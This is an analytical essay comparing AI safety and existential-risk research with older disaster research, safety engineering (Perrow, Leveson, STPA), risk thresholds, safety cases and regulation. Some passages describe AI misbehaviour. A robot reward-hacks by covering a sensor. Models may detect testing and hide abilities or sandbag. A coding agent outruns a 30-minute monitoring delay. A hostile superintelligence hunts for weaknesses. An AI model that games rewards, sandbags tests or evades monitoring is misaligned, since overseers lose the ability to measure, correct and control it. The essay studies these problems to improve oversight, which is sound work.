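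Maximin and maxipok are less distinct than Bostrom suggested. In 1971 Rawls listed conditions under which maximin is reasonable, including that the chooser has no reliable probabilities and cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on those conditions and added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. The remaining 1 per cent under "build slowly" might be Bostrom's cosmic accident, which no policy can affect. If a regulator excludes it, the worst case of building slowly becomes 100, and maximin favours the same policy as maxipok.

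### Whether maxipok was a reinvention

The results differ, so the charge fails on the first question of the test. Posner estimated what a catastrophe would cost at market-like prices, Weitzman showed that such a calculation might have no finite answer, and Sunstein asked when to ignore probabilities. None of them held that altruists should put the survival of humanity's potential before almost everything else. The closest match comes from disaster research and is probably later. *The need for a new narrative in an era of systemic existential threats*, a paper for the United Nations disaster agency (UNDRR), argues that existential risks should not, by definition, be traded off against other objectives.

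Researchers in the field could certainly have found the older work, and they did not ignore Posner. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, includes *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008), a chapter on disasters of low or unknown probability. Sunstein's 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, which defends maximin for some disasters, received less attention. Someone who recommended it on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, was surprised that nobody seemed to have mentioned it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

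Using this literature would probably not have changed Bostrom's maxipok rule, which rests on the number of future lives. It should have changed his argument against maximin, since the party objection works only against a version that Gardiner had already improved on. Graham and Wiener's work would also have helped anyone applying maxipok. Bostrom recognized that a precaution can raise other risks, and he wrote in *Superintelligence* that delaying AI would leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI might remove. But under maxipok only existential risks count in practice, so a measure that shifts a smaller harm from rich countries to poor ones seems to have no drawback. Graham and Wiener's categories were designed to identify that kind of harm.

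### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Posner and Bostrom both started from an event and asked how probable it was. Disaster researchers had moved away from this approach in the 1970s, when geographers began to argue that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. They separate the hazard (the potential cause of harm) from exposure (who or what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they are damaged). In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The following month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed around 500 in Chile, which, unlike Haiti, had enforced strict building codes for decades.

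Researchers often write risk as "hazard × exposure × vulnerability", sometimes with extra terms for the capacity to cope and the emergency response. Cooke warns against putting numbers into the formula, because its components overlap and affect one another. It is mainly useful as a reminder that there are several ways to reduce risk. For example, a village that can't prevent earthquakes can still reduce its exposure by moving off the fault, or its vulnerability by reinforcing its school.

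A related model, "pressure and release", traces vulnerability back to root causes such as the distribution of land and political power. These causes create more specific pressures, which produce unsafe conditions such as flimsy housing. The root causes are often so old or distant that people take them for granted.

Two articles brought this way of thinking into existential-risk research in 2018. In "Governing Boring Apocalypses", the article whose citations Cremer and Kemp counted, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas objected to the field's concentration on a short list of spectacular hazards. They argued that humanity could also be ruined by weaknesses that make an otherwise survivable shock fatal, or by slow decline without any single dramatic event. Their "existential vulnerabilities" include the lack of effective institutions for governing the world and the growing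 similarity of its societies, which might then all fail in the same way. Lauta specialized in disaster law, so he already worked in the older literature that he helped bring to the field.

Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER published "Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" in the same journal that year. They sorted scenarios by which critical systems fail, how the damage spreads around the world, and why attempts to prevent or limit it don't work. The first two dimensions correspond roughly to vulnerability and exposure. This classification is useful in practice because it shows where quite different hazards share a pathway. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way of growing food without much sun would help against all three.

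Some later evidence supports the worry about institutions. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 officials and others who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. They found widespread doubt that existing arrangements would cope with a global catastrophe. One interviewee who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be.

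People who expect the greatest danger to come from a hostile, superintelligent AI have a good reply to all this. Unlike an earthquake, such an AI could search for weaknesses. Suppose a society has ten fatal weaknesses and repairs nine of them. A hazard that strikes one of the ten at random is now fatal one time in ten instead of every time. An adversary that can find the remaining weakness still succeeds every time, so the nine repairs achieve nothing except perhaps some delay. An adversary more capable than its targets may also find weaknesses they did not know about.

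Risk analysts had already made a similar point about terrorism. American security agencies used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which Louis Anthony Cox criticised in 2008, partly because attackers adapt to the defences they see. A researcher who borrowed the disaster model could therefore have learned about its main limitation from existing work on risk.

Cooke answers the superintelligence case by looking at exposure. Nobody is exposed to a hostile superintelligence today, so a series of decisions would have to take humanity from unexposed to wholly exposed, and people could intervene at each one. This is sensible, but it amounts to preventing the hazard, which AI safety researchers were already trying to do. The disaster model adds more when the AI is weaker or when people misuse it. For example, a criminal with an AI model still has to break into a particular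 hospital's computers, and the hospital can keep backups.

By this test, the 2018 articles adapted the older literature, and the article by Liu, Lauta and Maas is the clearer case. The earlier work on lists of hazards neglected that literature rather than reinventing it, since its authors did not claim to have discovered vulnerability. The neglect probably changed their conclusions about pandemics and nuclear war, because whether people starve or go untreated afterwards depends heavily on food stocks, hospitals and governments. For a hostile superintelligence, the older model would have given prevention about the same priority.

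## How safety science explains accidents

Disaster researchers mostly study hazards that nobody can eliminate, while safety scientists study those that organisations build, such as reactors, chemical plants and airliners. Since the 1980s, safety scientists have argued about why these systems have accidents even when the people in charge are trying to keep them safe. Early AI safety researchers also wrote a lot about accidents, but they used the word in a narrower sense.

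### Perrow and Three Mile Island

When Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, he found no coherent theory of accidents in either engineering or social science, so he built one in *Normal accidents* (1984). According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of the book, four things went wrong at the reactor:

1. About a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused a false signal, which stopped the pumps that carried heat away from the reactor.
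2. Two emergency pumps started up, but maintenance workers had closed their valves two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have revealed this.
3. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out some coolant, and then stuck open.
4. The control panel indicated that the valve was shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close had gone out.

All this took thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, as their training required, to avoid overfilling a tank that absorbs pressure shocks. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released a third of the coolant, and more than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow says the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone.

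Perrow blamed the plant's unforeseeable interactions, which he called interactive complexity, and the lack of slack between its parts, which he called tight coupling. He sorted many kinds of system by these two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

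Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so when it cracks, the engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled enough that it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

Adding backups, the obvious remedy, helps less than it seems to. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. But if a maintenance crew leaves both valves shut one time in 10,000, the plant loses both pumps about 100 times as often. Backups also make a system more complex. Perrow saw a similar problem in management, because tightly coupled systems need central control while complex systems need decisions by the people on the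 spot. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or radically redesign systems that are complex, tightly coupled and potentially catastrophic.

Perrow thought that normal accidents, despite the name, were rare, and that most accidents had simpler causes, such as a broken part or rushed management. He didn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the Challenger shuttle as normal accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Because the theory includes no estimate of how rare normal accidents should be, a long period without one is little evidence against it.

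### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's test

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others instead studied organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, including two American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They argued that these "high-reliability organisations" make both safety and performance top priorities, learn from near misses and have plenty of backups. These organisations also shift between central and local control as the situation demands, which is an answer to Perrow's management problem. For instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt operations.

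The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Dafoe cited in his agenda. The record seemed to favour the optimists, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, so Sagan looked at the near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off and ran to fighters that carried nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

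The fact that somebody caught the mistake could count in favour of high reliability theory. But the theory also predicts that organisations learn from such episodes, and Sagan found that they often didn't, because of career interests and rivalries between units. He judged normal accident theory the better of the two. Perrow accepted Sagan's additions to it, the limits on what people in a large organisation can take in and the influence of group interests.

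### Leveson's system safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps are wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, usually with some loss of performance.

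They argue, against the high-reliability researchers, that air traffic control and peacetime carriers are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors so that one mistake doesn't spread. La Porte and a colleague had written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA never knew that much about the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. AI developers don't know that much about neural networks either, so a developer that copied a carrier crew's habits would lack the knowledge those habits depend on.

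Leveson's theory treats safety as a problem of control. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. Designers derive constraints from the hazards, such as "the core must stay covered with water", and a controller, either a person or a machine, has to enforce each one. To do this, the controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and an accurate model of the process. The operators at Three Mile Island had a goal and a way to act, but the indicator light gave them false feedback about the relief valve. Their model of the reactor was therefore wrong, and they made the accident worse by taking actions that were sensible under that model.

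In this theory, a reliable component can still be unsafe. A gas valve that opens on every command is reliable, but it is dangerous if the command comes at the wrong moment. A valve that tends to jam shut is unreliable but fairly safe. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software treated a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software each met their specifications, but nobody had specified what should happen when the two interacted.

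Leveson's theory is about as hard to refute as Perrow's, since an investigator can find some inadequate control after any accident. But it is more useful to a designer or a regulator, because applying it requires them to write down the constraints and decide who will enforce them.

### "Accidents" in AI safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the word its usual meaning among AI safety researchers. They define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. They illustrate five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

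- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (side effects).
- It covers a mess instead of removing it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to learn not to throw out people's belongings, although its supervisors can't check every item (scalable oversight).
- It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens (unsafe exploration).
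- It learns its habits in an office and applies them on a factory floor (distributional shift).

All five problems concern the robot and its training. The paper treats the supervisor as a source of training signal and does not consider that a supervisor may get bored or have a deadline. It hardly mentions the company that makes the robot. It cites some neighbouring engineering work, including the mathematical verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but none of its 170 references is to Perrow, Sagan, La Porte, Weick or Leveson.

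Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an accident that shows what this leaves out. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Distributional shift partly explains the crash, since the car's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. American investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed the risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to stop them from trusting the automation too much. Better training data might have saved the pedestrian, but a second person in the car might have too. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had already made this criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), where they compared three of the five problems with real cases.

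The narrower definition has an advantage, however. Leveson knew that software could correctly carry out the wrong instructions, and she traced nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements, not coding errors. But the lander's software did not search for ways to satisfy its requirements. A learning system does, and the better it gets at this, the more likely it is to find a loophole. Adding a safeguard can therefore create a new loophole. A second valve does not change how the first one behaves, but a robot rewarded according to a new dirt sensor can learn to cover that sensor. Neither Perrow nor the high-reliability researchers accounted for a component that is very effective at achieving the wrong goal.

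Later researchers have tended to separate this case from accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accidents" for unintended failures and uses "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate computers, similarly distinguishes general mistakes from coordinated action towards a harmful outcome the user never wanted.

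It would be unfair to expect a paper on machine learning to cover management. Dafoe assigned the technical questions to AI safety and "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used" to his own field, AI governance. But accidents like the one in Tempe don't divide this way, because the faulty software mattered only in combination with the distracted driver.

### Maas and Danzig

A few people applied normal accident theory to AI early on. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled, perhaps more so than nuclear plants. Nobody can fully predict how a neural network will behave, and software typically has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. AI systems in financial markets or on battlefields also act too fast for a person to step in. Maas worried that operators might not even recognise a near miss,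 and so would lose the main way other industries learn.

Maas then added the organisational causes that Amodei and colleagues had left out. A programmer with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret to protect its methods. Competition makes these problems worse, and at the extreme the interactions between rival military systems could escalate into a "flash war". Maas allowed for exceptions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences can be badly biased, but courts act slowly enough for someone to notice. His remedies, which he called largely speculative, include looser coupling, limits on speed and autonomy outside the intended setting, shared incident reports and a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw doesn't bring down every system.

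Maas conflates the opacity of a neural network with interactive complexity, which Perrow's theory treats separately. A neural network may be opaque as a single component, whereas interactive complexity arises between components. If a hospital uses an opaque model only to sort its post, a mistake by the model is an ordinary component failure. Perrow does list limited understanding as a feature of complex systems, so Maas's argument still holds, but only for particular uses of AI.

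Military analysts had made similar arguments slightly before Maas. He relied heavily on Scharre's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2016), including its account of how American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In one case the computer misidentified a British jet, and the crew did not override it in time. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), the army then took the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and an American pilot died.

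In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig predicts that the American national security establishment will repeatedly "lose control of what it creates", because complex, opaque and interacting technologies produce accidents. He argues that military superiority doesn't prevent these accidents, since deterrence only discourages deliberate attacks, and rivals who copy a technology may be less careful with it. He also expects little from keeping a human in the loop, because the person who approves a strike is not an independent check if a computer supplies all the information about the target. Danzig wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents, design systems that recover from failure, and work with opponents on reporting and shared controls. Dafoe thanked both Danzig and Maas in his research agenda, so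 their arguments were known at the centre of the field.

### Leveson's lessons, restated for AI

Maas cited Perrow and Sagan, but not La Porte, Weick or Leveson. Dobbe filled in the last of these with a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, built around seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012):

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe draws from it for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | A crime-prediction model can pass a fairness test and still lead to discrimination if the police already over-patrol some districts |
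| Accidents involve the whole system, not just a chain of events | The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 involved a design that let the driver stop paying attention, as well as a failure to detect a truck |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Training makes bad outputs less likely but guarantees nothing, so the system also needs fail-safes |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | A human overseer may only end up taking the blame for a bad design |
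| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Developers of large language models lack proper safety requirements to test them against |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Audits, investigations and reporting systems have to detect the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Staff must be able to report problems without fear of punishment |

The fifth lesson is the hardest to apply. An engineer can specify that a train's doors must stay shut while it moves, but it is much less clear which states a general-purpose language model must never enter, because people use it for almost anything. Dobbe admits that AI's flexibility makes it difficult to specify constraints and models of the process. He suggests that a developer who can't specify them has a reason not to use AI for the task.

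### Neglect, with some adaptation

The older work was easy to find. By 2014 Perrow's book had over 7,700 citations, according to the Policy Studies Organization's *Reimagining Perrow & Normal Accidents* (2014). Amodei and colleagues cited none of it, but their paper doesn't count as reinvention under the first question of the test, because it offered no theory of how organisations produce accidents. Their "wrong objective function" came closest to an older result, Leveson's flawed requirements, but they remarked that the issue arises in almost any engineering discipline, and their analysis of reward hacking goes beyond hers. If they had read Leveson, they would probably have kept their five problems and added a few, such as who has the authority to halt a deployment.

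Maas adapts earlier work and cites it, so the charge of reinvention fails here too. He leaves out Leveson, but including her work would have changed his emphasis more than his remedies, since she also favoured looser coupling and simpler designs. Maas follows Perrow in concluding that large, cascading errors in AI systems are inevitable. If he had considered Leveson's objection, he might have spent less of the paper on why accidents will happen and more on which constraints a regulator should impose on a given use of AI and who should check them.

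## Safety-engineering methods applied to frontier AI

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023), two researchers at GovAI, selected ten techniques that AI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They started from an international standard and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They admitted that the techniques would be obvious to risk managers in other industries, but called this a "feature, not a bug" because they expected AI companies' practice to have gaps.

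Koessler and Schuett cited the safety-engineering literature they adapted. They also credited Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who in 2017 had used fault trees to study how a superintelligent AI might take over. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Such borrowing from safety engineering was rare. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The early ones often dealt with the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control the bomb, while work based on reactor safety regulation is relatively new.

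Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended three of their ten techniques: lists that classify risks, structured rounds of expert forecasting, and risk matrices, which are grids that rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, a flaw that Louis Anthony Cox analysed in 2008. Suppose a grid puts everything from 10 to 100 deaths in one severity band and draws the line between "unlikely" and "possible" at 10 per cent. An 11 per cent chance of 11 deaths (1.2 expected deaths) then rates higher than a 9 per cent chance of 99 deaths (8.9). Koessler and Schuett gave the weakest of their three levels of recommendation to Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which avoids this problem because it does not rate risks.

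### Hazard analysis of a release decision

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the procedure for applying Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out its four stages for AI developers. A company's decision to release a model is a simple example.

The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as deaths in an attack that the model helped to plan, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. The analyst restates this hazard as a constraint that safeguards must match capabilities for as long as the model is available.

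The second stage is a chart of who controls what. Here a release committee can approve, restrict or withdraw a model, and engineers carry out its orders. The committee learns about the model from test results and incident reports. In the third stage, the analyst takes each order in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| How "approve release" can be unsafe | Example |
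|---|---|
| The committee doesn't give the order | It holds back a version that fixes a dangerous flaw, so the public goes on using the old one |
| It gives the order when it shouldn't | It approves a model whose safeguards fail against a known attack |
| It gives the order at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It approves the model before the tests for dangerous capabilities have finished |
| The order lasts too long or too short a time | The approval stays in force after the company connects the model to new tools that nobody has tested it with |

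Someone who asked only whether the new model was dangerous would probably miss the mistakes in the first and last rows. In the fourth stage, the analyst works out why a sensible committee might make each mistake. Perhaps the test results described an earlier version of the model, or a warning went unread over a weekend. Each explanation can be turned into a requirement, such as that approval lapses automatically whenever the model gets a new tool.

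The procedure does not have to take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They based the company on documents published by real developers. Those documents don't identify who can pause or restrict a model, or who must report incidents. They name a role that can widen a deployment but none that can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally, but outsiders can't check.

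They also found that some orders would come too late. Their reconstruction includes a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent issuing a command every two seconds would issue 900. An order to shut it down might then not stop anything important. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome.

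Some of the problems arise even when every control works as designed, and testing the model alone would not reveal them. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation, instead of judging the code independently. Over months, staff may also relax permissions, alerts and review rules under the same pressure to work faster, so that several safeguards weaken together.

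STPA also has weaknesses. Two competent analysts can draw different charts and find different hazards. The method produces a long list of hazards without probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because they had no data on how often anything goes wrong. Analysts can also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to put on the chart, which is a bigger problem with a general-purpose model than with a chemical plant.

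### Turning a tolerable harm rate into a limit

A risk threshold is a numerical limit on how likely a given harm may be, which STPA does not provide. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly chance of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

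Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on acceptable risk. Some instead had capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues suggested that companies could use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds.

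Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a government will tolerate one AI-assisted mass poisoning per company every 10,000 years:

1. The company has five models in use, so each may cause at most one attack in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 a year.
2. Experts expect 20 serious attempts a year with each model. Its full help would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by half a percentage point.
3. Without safeguards, the model would therefore cause 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 extra attacks a year.
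4. The safeguards may fail in at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 of attempts, which is 1 in 5,000.

Running the same calculation backwards gives a capability threshold. If the safeguards fail 1 time in 100, attackers get the model's full help in 0.2 attempts a year. The model may then raise the chance of success by at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. A model that helps more than this needs better safeguards before release.

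To be 95 per cent confident that safeguards fail less than 1 time in 5,000, a tester would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure, because the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* such trials is about 3/*n*. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, mention a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. The trials are not really independent either, because anyone who finds a working attack can share it.

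Worse, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a turbine blade, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better or hide an ability. If it does, even a million trials without a failure would reveal little about how it behaves in use.

The estimates in the second step are even less reliable. If there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguards can be allowed to fail at most 1 time in 50,000. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them until the estimates improve. That seems right, although it also lets a company dismiss an unwelcome estimate as unreliable.

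Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Researchers began adapting this method to AI in earnest in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues describe a project that produced nine models of cyberattacks. Its researchers broke each attack into steps, estimated the risk without AI, and used benchmark scores to help estimate how much AI changes it. This is possible because security firms have recorded attacks for decades. According to Carlucci and colleagues, no part of the method works for a loss of control over AI. Researchers have not agreed on how to divide the event into steps, it has never happened on a catastrophic scale, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are immature.

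More failure data would help, at least for smaller accidents, but governments have been slow to collect it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues built thresholds into a complete risk-management framework, adapting practices from nuclear power and aviation. A company first sets a limit on the risk it will tolerate, then translates that limit into pairs of thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one threshold in a pair, a measure of the safeguards must reach the other. These pairs are easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but someone still has to show that meeting them keeps the risk within the limit.

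### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Making that connection is the purpose of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and separately Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed them for frontier AI, and both groups cited the industries from which they had borrowed the idea. Google DeepMind later published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in outline runs:

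| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot cause severe harm within the company by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend |
| Argument | To do so, it would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and it lacks at least one of these |
| Evidence | Poor results on tests of the two abilities |

The claim depends on both the test results and the argument for why those results support it, so a critic can challenge either one.

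Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a DeepMind safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) objected that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In two earlier software failures, a single change got past ordinary checks and did serious damage. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

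The examples aren't fully decisive, because some may not count as severe harm. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition, which starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike failure arguably doesn't meet the definition Google DeepMind had given elsewhere, which was something that significantly harms humanity. But Google DeepMind's safety case didn't define severe harm, so readers couldn't tell from it which examples would count.

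The reviewers' judgement of the evidence is harder to answer. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities. Nobody had ruled out "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, although they praised the company for publishing it.

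People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and safety engineers have long warned that this leads to confirmation bias. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Leveson recommends starting by trying to show that the system is unsafe, and the reviewers of the Gemini case followed her advice.

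In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at York, a centre of safety-case research, argue that AI safety cases have departed from the original method. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case alongside the design and keep revising it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers mostly propose to write one when the model is finished, to justify its release. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, not only on whether it passes flight tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that justify what a company has already decided to do.

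AI developers depend much more than aircraft designers on testing the finished product, and carelessness doesn't fully explain this. An aircraft designer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it. AI developers can choose the training data and methods, but they can't yet calculate which abilities a model will have. A safety case that covered the whole of development would reveal this dependence on testing but wouldn't remove it.

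AI can now write safety documents, which creates another route to paper safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that producing a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever decides on a release make a separate case that they understand the system well enough, supported by tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

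### Dobbe on the International AI Safety Report

A safety case concerns a stated use, but general-purpose models have no single use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) made this objection to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. The experts defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and a system as AI models plus components such as filters and interfaces. This definition of a system leaves out operators, work rules and the people affected, so remedies such as staff training or a ban on a particular use are easy to overlook.

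Dobbe thinks the experts confused safety with reliability, the mistake Leveson had warned about. Pilots, for instance, fly safely with unreliable weather forecasts because they can respond to the conditions they find. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that for many critical tasks people should use simpler systems or no AI. He acknowledges that the experts recommended system-safety methods, but they left this out of their summary.

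Context matters for a hospital or a police force, which can decide how its staff use a model. It matters less if the danger is that anyone with an internet connection could get instructions for making a pathogen. The developer cannot redesign that person's workplace, so safety depends largely on how reliably the model refuses. Dobbe's criticism is therefore stronger for ordinary accidents than for the deliberate misuse that worries many AI governance researchers.

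### Methods or vocabulary

Companies have adopted some of safety engineering's methods as well as its vocabulary, but they have tended to leave out the parts that would bind them. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions, but no systematic way of looking for hazards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added safety cases, or something close to them, to their frameworks, but only for certain risks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example and found that a robot maker that builds a frontier model into its product still can't get a safety case for the model from its developer.

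Ziosi and colleagues report that companies still mostly judge what is acceptable by a model's capabilities, often without a safety margin. Many also measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But marginal risk, if used loosely, can hide a steady increase in total risk. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its starting level.

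The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies must model how a risk could lead to harm and decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. They must also bring in independent assessors under certain conditions, monitor models after release, and give written reasons for going ahead. These requirements include much of what a safety engineer would ask for, although Dobbe had complained that the drafters split technical and organisational questions between separate working groups.

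The Code is much less demanding about numbers. Under the Code, companies define risk tiers by what a model can do and may add estimates of risk, which can be as vague as "moderate". A company could therefore do the full calculation for the mass poisoning or just give the risk as "moderate". The company also sets its own limit on risk, whereas in American aviation the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen and the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft will meet that standard.

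## Ways of regulating firms that know more than the regulator

No government knows as much about a frontier model as the company that trained it. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures because they can check their judgement against decades of accident data, but AI regulators have no comparable record. Scholars of regulation had already studied the problem of regulators knowing less than firms in slaughterhouses and chemical plants, and by 2003 they had a fairly good account of what a regulator can do about it and how those efforts tend to go wrong.

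### Rules, results and plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compared three tools. A prescriptive rule tells a firm what to do, a performance standard tells it what result to achieve, and management-based regulation makes it plan for its own risks. The right choice depends mostly on what the regulator can find out cheaply:

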